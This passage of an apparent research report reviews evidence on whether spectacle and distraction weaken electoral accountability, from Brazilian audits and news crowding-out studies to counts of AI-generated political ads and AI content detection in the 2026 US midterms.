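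Local radio strengthened both reactions. In towns with one AM station, early audit results cut the chance of re-election by 11 percentage points where auditors had found two violations, and raised it by 17 points where they had found none. Opponents also spread the news. In Viçosa, Alagoas, a challenger publicised the report with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre, and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

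These results are less certain than the use of a lottery suggests. The lottery didn't decide which towns had radio stations, although the radio result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, income and political competition. The size of the punishment also depends on how the analysis handles the few towns with the most violations. If it includes every town and assumes that each further violation has the same effect, the estimate is 3.8 points per violation and could be due to chance. When Ferraz and Finan left out towns with more than five violations, the estimate rose to 7 points.

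A much larger effort found almost no effect. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a set of field experiments that separate research teams designed together. The teams published their analysis plans before seeing any data and promised to report the results whatever they were. They ran six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, and had to abandon a seventh in India.

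In each trial, a random group of voters privately received accurate information about an incumbent by leaflet, text message or video within two months of an election. The information compared the politician with others, on participation in parliament in Benin and on misuse of municipal money in Mexico. In most trials, the researchers had asked voters beforehand what they believed, so they could separate those who would receive good news from those who would receive bad news. The information could surprise many voters, because the correlation between their beliefs and politicians' performance was only 0.05.

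Across 24,007 observations, good news changed support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points and bad news by 0.4 points. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for bad news was positive, although bad news should cost votes. Fewer than 1 percent of the 18,886 variations of the analysis showed a significant effect on vote choice. People's views of the politicians' honesty and effort also hardly changed.

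The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Ferraz and Finan mostly measured whether mayors won, and a small change in votes can decide who wins. They estimated that early audits reduced the change in vote share by about 3 points among mayors who ran again. In Metaketa I, the plausible effects of bad news range from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5. An average loss of 2 points, enough to matter to politicians, is compatible with both.

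Differences in delivery probably explain much of the rest. A leaflet reaches one household, and its reader doesn't know whether anyone else has seen it. When a radio host reads out an audit, listeners know that their neighbours heard it too, opponents campaign on it, and the mayor has to respond. Three of the Metaketa teams told voters in public, and good news then had a large effect, though most of that effect came from one study. Country alone can't explain the difference, since one of the trials that informed voters privately took place in Brazil and told them about irregularities in municipal accounts.

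The American newspapers also differ from the leaflets in that they covered representatives for years, so politicians had time to adapt. A study of a single message in the last two months of a campaign could not detect that kind of effect.

This suggests that the effect of spectacle depends heavily on which stories it displaces. Voters who miss one more routine fact about their representative's attendance probably wouldn't have acted on it. They lose more if a serious scandal never becomes something everyone discusses. The null results also come from giving people extra information, so we can't assume that taking away news they rely on would have as little effect.

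### Sharks and football

Some researchers think voters also punish governments for things no government could control. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels examined a series of shark attacks that killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916. President Woodrow Wilson was running for re-election that November, and they estimate that his vote in the state's beach counties was about 3 percentage points lower than expected from the 1912 result. Tourists had stayed away, hotels had lost money, and voters had apparently blamed the president. Achen and Bartels call this "blind retrospection".

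Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) re-examined the case using every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little systematic evidence that attacks reduced the vote for the president's party. The New Jersey result became smaller or less certain when they made other reasonable choices, such as leaving out different counties. Achen and Bartels answered that their own choices reflected the state's politics at the time. No statistical method can settle that dispute with about twenty counties and one summer of attacks, and the longer record seems the better guide.

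Researchers have had a similar debate about college football. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo (2010) found that when a local college team won in the ten days before an election, the party in office gained 1.61 percentage points of the vote in the team's home county. Wins that were unexpected given the betting odds also had an effect. The researchers suggested that people in a good mood after a win judge the government more kindly.

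Fowler and Pablo Montagnes (2015) accepted that the design was sound but argued that the result was due to chance. They tested what else should be true if football changed votes. The effect should be larger where people care more about college football, but they found it was larger where people cared less. It should be weaker when the incumbent isn't on the ballot, but it was just as strong. Professional football, which is more popular, had no effect. Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied that the evidence as a whole still supported them. Fowler and Montagnes have the stronger case, because it is hard to explain why a mood effect wouldn't be larger where people care more about the game.

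The dispute matters for AI-generated spectacle because it concerns whether mood alone can change votes. If a football win could raise a government's vote, a triumphant video might too, without changing anyone's opinion of the economy. But the football evidence is weak, so this idea has little support from real elections. That weakness also suggests that voters are more sensible than the shark story implies, so there is more accountability for spectacle to weaken.

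### The last few months

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher knows how well the "government" has performed. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012) had people play a game in which an "allocator", standing in for a politician, paid them varying sums over many rounds. The players then chose whether to keep the allocator or take a new one. The researchers told them that they would earn the most by weighing all the rounds equally.

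Players still gave too much weight to recent rounds when they learned of the vote shortly before it took place. The result of an unrelated lottery also affected their choices, which suggests that luck can influence a vote even if football doesn't. In a third experiment, rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance led players to give it more weight. These were small games with low stakes, but the last result is close to the worry about spectacle, because a few words changed what players based their judgments on even though they could see the full record.

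Voters in real elections also favour the recent past. American presidential results follow economic growth in the election year much more closely than growth over the whole term. Suppose one government has yearly growth of 1, 1, 1 and 5 percent, and another has 3, 3, 3 and 1. The second has done better overall, but a voter who remembers only the last year will prefer the first. Healy and Lenz (2014) found that people want to judge presidents on the whole term, but use the last year because it comes to mind more easily. The bias disappeared when people saw the figure for the whole term.

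If that is right, distraction matters most in the months before an election. Many voters would forget a scandal from a president's second year by election day anyway, but a video that draws attention away from a scandal in October of an election year could keep them from considering it when they vote.

### Why a real loss could stay hidden

A simple calculation shows how much accountability a government could escape without anyone being able to prove it. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a government fails at something important, half of voters notice, and each of those becomes 8 percentage points more likely to vote against it. The penalty is

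$$0.5 \times 8 = 4 \text{ points.}$$

Now suppose spectacle crowds out some of the coverage, so that only 40 percent notice. The penalty falls by a fifth, to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, which raises the government's vote by only 0.8 points.

No one could detect a difference of that size from a single result, such as the US midterms of November 2026. The governing party would still lose votes, only slightly fewer, and its result also depends on its candidates, its opponents and the economy. If results typically miss a good forecast by about 3 points, researchers would need roughly 220 elections with the spectacle and 220 without it to detect the difference reliably. An experiment would need about 61,000 people in each of two groups. Metaketa I, though large, could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

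This 0.8-point difference in vote share could still decide who governs. If the voters who would have defected had switched to the other main party, the margin would have changed by 1.6 points, which is more than Trump's 2024 margin in Wisconsin (0.9 points) or Michigan (1.4 points).

Measuring whether people noticed is much easier. An experiment with about 400 people in each group could detect a fall in awareness from 50 to 40 percent. The 8-point increase in defection among people who notice is harder to estimate, because the people whom spectacle distracts may not be typical. If they follow politics so little that they would never have switched, the penalty falls by less than 0.8 points. If they are the voters without a settled party, whom news seems to influence most, it falls by more. Spectacle might also shrink the 8-point increase itself, by making people who did notice give the failure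 less weight. If 40 percent noticed and each was only 6 points more likely to defect, the penalty would be 2.4 points, and the government would have escaped two-fifths of the original 4-point penalty.

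## Did political distraction work before generative AI?

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and affected about 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief to India. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

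The shooting crowded out news of the storm, but nobody staged it as a diversion. Two storms prove little, but *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) found the same pattern across about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. About a fifth received relief from the responsible US office, and about a tenth appeared on the networks' evening news.

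The worst disasters attract both cameras and aid, so comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would mislead. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for influences on coverage that were unrelated to how badly the victims needed help. They used the Olympic Games, whose dates organisers fix years ahead, and the general crowding of the news, which they called "news pressure" and measured by the minutes a newscast gave to its top three segments. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three segments averaged sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme, and NBC reported nothing but the verdict.

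When the top three segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. If crowded news affects relief only by keeping disasters off the screen, dividing one change by the other gives the effect of coverage itself:

$$\frac{\text{change in the chance of relief}}{\text{change in the chance of coverage}} = \frac{-3}{-4} = 0.75$$

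A disaster that lost its place in the news was therefore about 75 percentage points less likely to receive relief. The Olympics lowered coverage by about 5 points and relief by about 6. Dividing 6 by 5 gives an effect of 120 points, which is impossible for a probability, so these estimates are rough. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg put the effect at 68 points, with a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

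That figure applies only to borderline disasters, which networks cover on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. The researchers thought the average effect across all disasters was at most about 16 points. Whatever else was on television, the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have brought American aid and many small disasters would have brought none. Domestic politics probably works similarly. Other news will not hide a banking collapse, but it may well hide a moderate failure that would have made the news in a quiet week.

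The calculation fails if big events also distract the officials who decide on aid. Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the four most politically charged Summer Games, and the link between the Olympics and relief stayed as strong. They also dropped the busiest third of each year's news, and the estimates were similar but far less certain. The baseball World Series, which has little to do with politics, seemed to reduce coverage and relief by similar amounts, though chance could explain that result. These checks make it unlikely that distracted officials explain the drop in relief, but they don't rule it out.

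But they also found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported a similar disaster on another continent in the previous three days. A story can therefore increase coverage of related stories while reducing coverage of unrelated ones. The jet video may have increased coverage of the "No Kings" protests in the same way.

Eisensee and Strömberg measured how officials behaved, not what viewers thought or how they voted. Their evidence fits Snyder and Strömberg's finding that members of Congress did more for their districts where newspapers covered them more.

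### Choosing a busy day

Officials who understand crowding out can time unwelcome announcements to coincide with bigger news. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, suggested in a memo that colleagues use the day to release any news they hoped "to bury". On 13 July 1994, the day Italy reached the football World Cup final, Silvio Berlusconi's government issued a decree that freed hundreds of politicians facing corruption charges. Neither attempt worked. Moore's memo leaked, and after an outcry the Italian government abandoned its decree within days. These cases are a biased sample, however, because successful attempts tend to go unnoticed.

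*Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) tests whether Israel timed its military operations in the West Bank and Gaza between 2000 and 2011 for days when American television would be busy with other news. Durante and Zhuravskaya used political and sports calendars to list events that reliably dominate US news, such as primaries, general elections and presidential inaugurations. Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2 percent of the days just before such events and on 38.7 percent of other days, according to Zhuravskaya's *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017).

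Several comparisons support the idea that the timing was deliberate. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such pattern for earthquakes and other disasters, whose timing nobody controls, or for targeted killings of individual militants, which the army carries out whenever it gets the chance. The pattern appeared in attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not in attacks with light ones. Palestinian attacks did not follow the American news calendar.

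Durante and Zhuravskaya attribute the timing of the operations, a day before the distracting event, to how American networks covered attacks. Reports on the day of an attack gave the number of victims, while reports a day later were much more likely to include grieving relatives and funerals. An attack on the eve of an election therefore avoided the more damaging reports, which would have aired on election day.

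The motive is only inferred from dates. Elections and inaugurations also occupy American officials, so Israeli planners may have counted on a distracted White House as well as distracted viewers. Moshe Ya'alon, then about to become the army's chief of staff, said in 2002 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark because they were harder to photograph then, which at least shows that planners thought about cameras. Durante and Zhuravskaya did not test whether the timing improved American opinion of Israel.

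Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media attention and strategic timing in politics*, applied the same method to US presidents' executive orders, which direct the government without a vote in Congress and which a president can sign on any day. They matched 1,647 orders from 1979 to 2016 with the evening news, leaving out any story on the subject of an order so that coverage of the order itself would not count as news crowding it out.

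When the opposing party controlled at least one house of Congress, presidents were more likely to sign executive orders on the eve of busy news days. If the next day's top three stories together ran five minutes longer, the chance of an order rose by 2.3 percentage points, from about 10%. There was no such pattern under a friendly Congress, which would be less likely to criticise an order. The effect came from orders on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed, and it depended on news that presidents could foresee. Earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings crowded the news just as much, but presidents did not sign more orders before them.

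The benefit to presidents was probably small. Television covered only about 1.4 percent of orders on the day of signing or the day after, so presidents had little publicity to avoid for most of them. Under a divided government, coverage of an order was associated with a 0.7-point rise in the share of Americans who disapproved of the president. This is only a correlation, since networks may have covered the orders most likely to annoy people. A president who signs a few controversial orders on busy days might avoid a fraction of a point of disapproval.

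Djourelova and Durante also asked whether presidents make the distracting news themselves. They split the foreseeable news into stories that mentioned the president, about 15 percent of the total, and stories that did not. Executive orders coincided with both kinds. A president may have staged a speech to cover an order, or may have done several things in a busy week, and Djourelova and Durante say their data cannot distinguish creating a distraction from exploiting one. A politician who uses AI-generated spectacle as a diversion is creating the distraction, and the study's evidence is weakest on that behavior.

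### Posting when the news is bad

Distractions that a president creates are much harder to study than events like football finals, because the president may be creating them in response to political trouble. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories about a scandal on an ordinary day, when the president posts 5 times. On a bad day, the editors plan 30 stories, but the president posts 15 times and the posts push out 4 stories, so 26 appear. Anyone comparing the two days will see more posts alongside more scandal coverage and conclude that the posts failed.

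The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Coverage of a scandal usually peaks and then fades on its own, so if the president posts most at the peak, the posts will seem to have caused the next day's decline. Researchers can avoid both mistakes if something unrelated to the news changes how much the president posts. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used the days Trump played golf in this way when they studied his tweets about Muslims.

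Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, had no such outside event to work with. They studied the first two years of Trump's first term, when the prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. For each day they counted the *New York Times* items and ABC evening news headlines that contained "Russia" or "Mueller". They also counted how often Trump's tweets contained "China", "jobs" or "immigration", three subjects he liked to talk about. Their model has two equations:

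$$T_t = a + b\,M_t + \text{controls}, \qquad M_t = c + d\,T_{t-1} + \text{controls}$$

$T_t$ is the number of keyword mentions in tweets on day $t$ and $M_t$ is the amount of Russia and Mueller coverage that day. We should see a positive $b$ if Trump responded to threatening coverage by changing the subject, and a negative $d$ if that worked. The controls allow for differences between weeks, long-term trends and each day's similarity to the days before it.

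Both estimates had the expected sign. For the *Times*, $b$ was 0.012 and $d$ was −0.40, which together imply a very small effect. A hundred extra articles about Russia or Mueller were associated with 1.2 extra keyword mentions, and those mentions with about half an article less the next day. Tweets on other subjects might have reduced coverage further.

The evidence that Trump changed the subject is also firmer than the evidence that doing so reduced coverage. The link between tweets and reduced coverage narrowly missed statistical significance for each of the two outlets and reached it only when Lewandowsky and colleagues averaged them. When they estimated the equations for both claims together, using one day's tweets to predict the next day's coverage, none of the three results was significant. They acknowledge that this half of their argument is weaker.

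As a check, they repeated the analysis with subjects that posed no threat to Trump. Coverage of Brexit had no significant relationship with his tweets in either direction. This check offers limited reassurance because the estimated response to Brexit coverage (0.028) was larger than the response to Russia and Mueller coverage, and so imprecise that a formal test found no significant difference between the two.

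A broader check searched all pairs of words from a list of 55 that Trump used often for pairs whose use rose with threatening coverage and preceded a fall in it. When the check was repeated with coverage of skiing, football, gardening, vegetarian food and the economy, only 2 of 7,425 tests showed that pattern, about a fortieth of the figure for Russia and Mueller. This suggests something distinctive about the inquiry. A harder test would use another ongoing Washington story of similar size, since gardening news rarely surges and fades as a scandal does.

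Other causes could still produce the result. For example, if the administration announced tariffs, Trump would tweet about China and the *Times* would need space to cover the tariffs, so the announcement rather than the tweets could reduce coverage of the inquiry. The controls also include no separate term for the day of the week, although newspaper coverage and perhaps presidents' tweeting follow weekly patterns. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn their results, and found that the reduction in coverage would be easier to overturn than Trump's change of subject. They also say they cannot tell whether Trump acted deliberately.

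Even if the diversion worked as described, its effect on accountability is unclear. Voters may reasonably judge a president on jobs, trade and immigration, so moving attention from an inquiry to these issues weakens scrutiny of the president's conduct but may strengthen scrutiny of policy.

An episode from late 2016 is closer to spectacle. Trump attacked the cast of a Broadway play on Twitter at about the time the public learned of his $25 million settlement of lawsuits against Trump University. People searched Google much more for the play than for the settlement. The search data cannot show how many people would have looked up the settlement if he had not tweeted, and legal settlements usually attract less interest than celebrity quarrels.

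### Filling the space

A government that controls the main media can distract people on a much larger scale. Lewandowsky and colleagues recount that after an earthquake in Yunnan province in August 2014, Chinese media filled with stories about an internet celebrity who had apparently confessed to gambling and prostitution. The Chinese Red Cross had to ask the public to ignore the scandal.

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, used leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people, to study what paid government commentators write. They extracted 43,757 posts that commentators had reported to the office as completed work. The posts mostly praised China, its revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime, and many were published at the same time. The commentators almost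 never argued, although scholars, journalists and Chinese internet users had mostly believed that they argued with the government's critics. In a sample of posts by people whom other users had accused of being paid, about two-thirds did taunt foreign countries or argue.

King, Pan and Roberts estimate that the government produces about 448 million of these posts a year. They infer from the posts' cheerful content and coordinated timing that the government wants to draw attention away from subjects that could lead people to act together. The leak gives them unusually direct evidence of what officials ordered, which studies of Trump's tweets lack. They extrapolated the national figure from one district's records, but surveyed suspected commentators elsewhere to check their method.

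They provide much less evidence on whether the distraction succeeded. Officials presumably order more posts when they fear unrest, so reverse causation is again a problem. If no protest follows, the posts or the police may have prevented it, or it may never have been likely. The government also deletes posts that might bring people onto the streets, so it rarely relies on distraction alone.

### Entertainment as a slower route

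Distraction might also work over years, by changing what people enjoy watching and how much they care about politics. Italy is a useful test case because Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, reached some towns earlier than others. In 1985 about half the population could receive a good signal, and by the end of 1990 nearly everyone could. Until 1991 Mediaset's channels showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and light entertainment but no news programmes, while the public broadcaster, RAI, concentrated on news and education.

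*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares towns that had earlier and later access to Mediaset. A plain comparison could mislead if the network had favoured richer or more conservative areas. The paper therefore uses the locations and power of Mediaset's 1,710 transmitters to calculate each town's signal strength, both with the actual terrain and without hills in the way. Two nearby towns could get different reception because of a ridge between them, and a ridge has no obvious connection with politics. Berlusconi had also taken over most of the transmitters from local stations a decade before he entered politics.

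Towns with early access to the channels gave Berlusconi's party about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994, the first time he ran, and the advantage lasted for five elections, until 2008. The effect was close to 10 points among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 when the channels arrived, the groups that watched the most television. Those who had watched as children did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy as adults and took less interest in politics. In 2013 the advantage passed to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo, which suggests that early viewers had come to prefer a kind of politician rather than Berlusconi in particular.

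The design deals well with reverse causation, because no politician was aiming these programmes at an election. Its relevance to accountability is less direct, because Durante and colleagues measured support for a party and did not test whether early viewers punished a bad government less. The older viewers' behaviour also has a more ordinary explanation. They had grown attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi.

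The American political scientist Matthew Baum was more hopeful about entertainment. In articles from 2002 onwards and the book *Soft News Goes to War* (2003), Baum argued that talk shows and celebrity programmes bring politics to people who would otherwise follow none. Such programmes cover a war or a scandal as a human drama, so viewers drawn by the drama become aware of the event. Baum and Angela Jamison later found that, among Americans who knew little about politics, those who watched daytime talk shows were more likely to vote for the candidate closest to their own views.

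Markus Prior challenged this in 2003, finding that people who preferred soft news enjoyed it but did not know much more about politics than others. Baum replied that factual quizzes can miss what these viewers gain, since people may pay attention to an issue and form an opinion without remembering names. Both may be right about different things, but both relied mainly on surveys, and people who choose talk shows differ from those who don't in ways that researchers can only partly adjust for. The Italian evidence of cause and effect is stronger.

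The Italian and American results conflict less given what viewers would otherwise have watched. Mediaset carried almost no news in the 1980s, and its viewers could have watched RAI, which carried a lot. The American viewers Baum studied would mostly have watched other entertainment, and the programmes they chose carried some politics. Similarly, a mocking video about a hospital closure might inform someone who never sees the news but distract someone who would have read a report about it.

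### Without the half-hour newscast

Much of this evidence comes from a period when a few editors decided what most people saw. Crowding out was so clear in the disaster study because an evening newscast lasts half an hour, and time given to the Olympics was taken from other stories. A news website can publish both. Readers still have limited time and must choose what to read, but they no longer all miss the same story on the same evening. News of a failure that reaches only some people's feeds is less likely to become a subject that everybody discusses, and that kind of widespread discussion mattered when Brazilian voters punished their mayors.

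The timing of announcements should persist through this change better than most of the other effects, because politicians need only know when a predictable event will happen. It may help them less than it did, though, because the presidents in Djourelova and Durante's data were avoiding a critical report the next evening, and an opponent can now post a critical video within minutes.

Distractions that a politician creates may still need journalists to spread them. Trump's tweets could push coverage of the Mueller investigation out of the *Times* only if editors changed what they printed, and people who don't follow a politician usually learn about a provocative post from the news. If editors ignored the post, it would mainly reach supporters, who were the least likely to punish the politician. Flooding social media with posts depends less on editors. Generative AI removes much of the labour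 that China's 448 million posts required, but in a democracy the opposition can use the same tools, and no censor removes competing stories.

Mediaset's influence depended on viewers having very few channels and watching them for years. Personal feeds are different, so the size of the Italian effect is weak evidence of what AI clips will do. If AI clips did affect children in a similar way, it would take a long time to find out. Italians who were under 10 when Mediaset arrived first voted in the 1990s, and most children of that age in 2026 will not vote in a national election until the late 2030s.

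## How much AI-generated political content is there, and who sees it?

In the 2024 campaign, American political advertisers spent less than $50,000 on ads that researchers could identify as AI-made. In the 2026 midterms they spent about $187 million. These figures measure how much airtime and online space advertisers bought, not how many people saw the ads or whether the same people saw them repeatedly. Researchers have measured AI political content more closely in the United States than anywhere else, but even there they know much more about how much is produced than about who sees it.

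### Counting the ads

The spending figures up to October 2026 come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks election advertising. They are estimates from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising. The project's first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found 33 AI ads by late May. The group found them by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with a disclosure label and watching for deepfakes. By the time of the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), its staff were also flagging ads that looked AI-made while they catalogued advertising in general, and the team then confirmed each case. The list covers broadcast television, streaming television and online ads.

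Most of the October count comes from two trade and business reports. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists spending by party, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) adds the Democratic share and the share with labels.

| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads from Democratic or liberal sponsors | Ads with a disclosure label |
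|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October 2026 (ads to 11 October) | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

All of these totals are too low because coders can easily miss a generated handshake that replaces stock footage, though they notice a deepfake such as the one in the Maine governor's race, in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. No federal rule requires a label, and Greenwood reports that only 30 states require one of any kind.

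Some of the growth probably comes from more thorough searching, because in May the group's staff had only just started checking ads themselves. But 20 of the 33 ads on the May list had first appeared since the beginning of April, which suggests that campaigns were also using AI more. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, 83 percent said they used AI tools at work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

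The falling share of labelled ads is harder to interpret, because a search for labels finds most labelled ads straight away, while unlabelled ones turn up only when a journalist or coder notices them. The May list therefore probably overrepresented labelled ads, and their share would have fallen as the search widened even if campaigns had not changed their behaviour. For the same reason, the true share of AI ads with a label is probably below 27 percent.

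### Which party buys them

By October, Republican sponsors accounted for 81 percent of the ads identified as AI-made and 88 percent of the spending on them. Their share of political advertising in general was much smaller. In early October, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for about 40 percent of ad spending in the Senate races in Ohio, Texas, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Republicans therefore put a much larger part of their advertising money than Democrats did into ads that researchers could recognise as AI-made.

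The method could exaggerate the gap if Democrats mostly use AI in ways nobody notices, but probably not enough to explain a ratio of almost seven to one. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI ads because their party's leaders support the technology. Republicans interviewed for Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) gave another reason, that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make. Some campaign operatives warned in the same article that voters might dismiss the ads as AI slop or conclude that the people behind them are dishonest.

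*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported the final figure after the election and said that Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads. The 90 percent is probably a share of spending. In October, about 42 of the 220 ads came from other sponsors. For those 42 to make up only a tenth of all ads, the total would have had to reach about 420 in little over three weeks, with every new ad Republican. A rise in the Republican share of spending from 88 to 90 percent is much more plausible. Deck doesn't name the Wesleyan project as the source, but says that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the project's estimate for that year.

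### A small part of all advertising

Identified AI ads accounted for only a small share of campaign advertising. By 29 October the Wesleyan project's total for political ads had passed $7 billion. That total probably covers House, Senate and governors' races, since those are the races in the August total of just under $3 billion in the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). If so, AI ads made up at most

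$$\frac{187}{7{,}000} \approx 2.7\%$$

of the spending, and somewhat less once the last days of the campaign are included. In late May the equivalent figure was about 1 percent. Measured against the $11.6 billion that AdImpact expected advertisers to spend on all races, a forecast that TV Technology's *Study* reports, the share is 1.6 percent.

If AI ads cost as much per viewer as other ads, someone who saw 200 political ads during the campaign would have seen about five that researchers could identify as AI-made. The true number would be higher because of the undercount. It would also vary a lot by place, since AI ads had run in 34 states by October and some contests had far more of them than others.

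Texas had some of the most conspicuous examples. According to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), Republicans John Cornyn and Ken Paxton and Democrat Jasmine Crockett all used AI to some extent in the state's Senate primaries. Paxton's campaign later published an ad in which an AI version of the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. The National Republican Senatorial Committee showed an AI Talarico reading aloud old social media posts that he had written but never read on camera. Both sides also used AI widely in the Kentucky primary that Republican congressman Thomas Massie lost in May.

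Ads like these are political spectacle, but the totals also include ads that used AI only to tidy up a background or fill a gap in the footage. So the $187 million may overstate spending on AI-generated spectacle, even though it understates spending on ads that use AI. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, which suggests that much of the identified spending went on mockery.

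### Websites, emails and posts on X

Paid ads are a small part of what candidates publish. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) tried to measure AI use in the rest. They listed 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator in elections from 2023 to 2025, and collected text and images from their websites, emails and X accounts. They could calculate an AI score for only about 7,100, because they found no website or account for many of the others.

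To detect AI writing they used Pangram, a commercial program that rates a passage from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (entirely AI-written). For images they asked one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4-mini, whether each picture was AI-generated. They then combined the results into one score for each campaign:

$$M = \frac{T}{T+P}\,M_{\text{text}} + \frac{P}{T+P}\,M_{\text{image}}$$

Here $T$ and $P$ are the numbers of text samples and pictures, $M_{\text{text}}$ is the average text rating, with longer passages counting for more, and $M_{\text{image}}$ is the share of pictures the model flagged. A candidate with 10 text samples averaging 0.10 and 40 pictures, 2 of them flagged, would score 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06.

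The detectors flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images. The image figure is not very reliable. The researchers tested the image detector on 340 images that an earlier project had sorted, half of them AI-generated. It agreed with the earlier labels 78.3 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 ordinary images, or one in ten, and missed about 56 of the 170 AI-generated ones, or a third.

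If the model made mistakes at the same rate on campaign images, it would have flagged about 10 percent of them even if none were AI-generated, which is more than the 6.1 percent it did flag. The error rate was probably lower, because campaign images are presumably easier to judge than the mix of images ordinary users post. Some of the earlier labels may also have been wrong. Even so, this test can't establish what share of candidates' images were AI-generated. Comparisons between groups of candidates are more reliable, as long as the model makes similar mistakes for each group.

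Scores rose between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. The average for US House candidates more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.135, but only six House seats were up in 2025, all in special elections, so the 2025 average comes from at most 12 candidates. Forty-four states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025, so some of the increase in state scores may reflect which states voted. A rise is still very likely, given how much better and cheaper the tools became, but the study provides a poor estimate of its size.

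Challengers used more detectable AI than incumbents. Incumbents' scores were 0.014 lower on average, or about 20 percent, after allowing for party, type of race, funding and state law. Funding made little difference. Republicans scored about 5 percent higher than Democrats.

That 5 percent gap is much smaller than the one in advertising, and the two measures cover different things. Gueorguieva and colleagues left out video, and their text score rises when a campaign uses a chatbot to write an issues page, which is not spectacle and may give voters more policy to read. Both parties seem to use AI at similar rates for routine writing and pictures, while Republicans use it much more often in recognisably AI-made ads.

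The result for incumbents matters for accountability because only politicians who have held office have a record to distract voters from. If AI were mainly a way for officeholders to hide their records, we might expect them to use it more than their challengers do, but in this everyday material they used it less. However, the party in power in Washington bought most of the AI ads in 2026, often against opponents such as Talarico, who had no Senate record to defend. An ad that mocks a challenger could still keep attention off the governing party's record, although campaigns also mock challengers without AI.

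Candidates rarely told voters that they had used AI. Among thousands of websites, the researchers found only one that disclosed AI-generated content, and it didn't specify which content. They also checked by hand 505 posts on X with images that the model had flagged, and neither the candidates nor the platform had labelled any of them. Some of those images presumably weren't AI-generated and needed no label. Campaign spending records were also of limited help in identifying AI use, because only four candidates reported paying for a tool that can make images or graphics.

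### Do state laws reduce it?

Twenty-six states passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025, mostly aimed at deceptive content. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for yearly changes common to all states. Across all offices, they found no link between the laws and AI use. The estimated difference was slightly negative (−0.018 on an adjusted scale), with a plausible range from −0.059 to 0.023.

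Candidates for federal office used less AI where a law applied, by 0.035 on the same scale, but state and city candidates showed no detectable difference. The federal result is weaker than it looks, because 938 of the 956 federal candidates on the researchers' list ran in November 2024. In most states, federal candidates faced the same legal position throughout the study, so a before-and-after comparison relies on the few states that also held special elections. The researchers warn that the result isn't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

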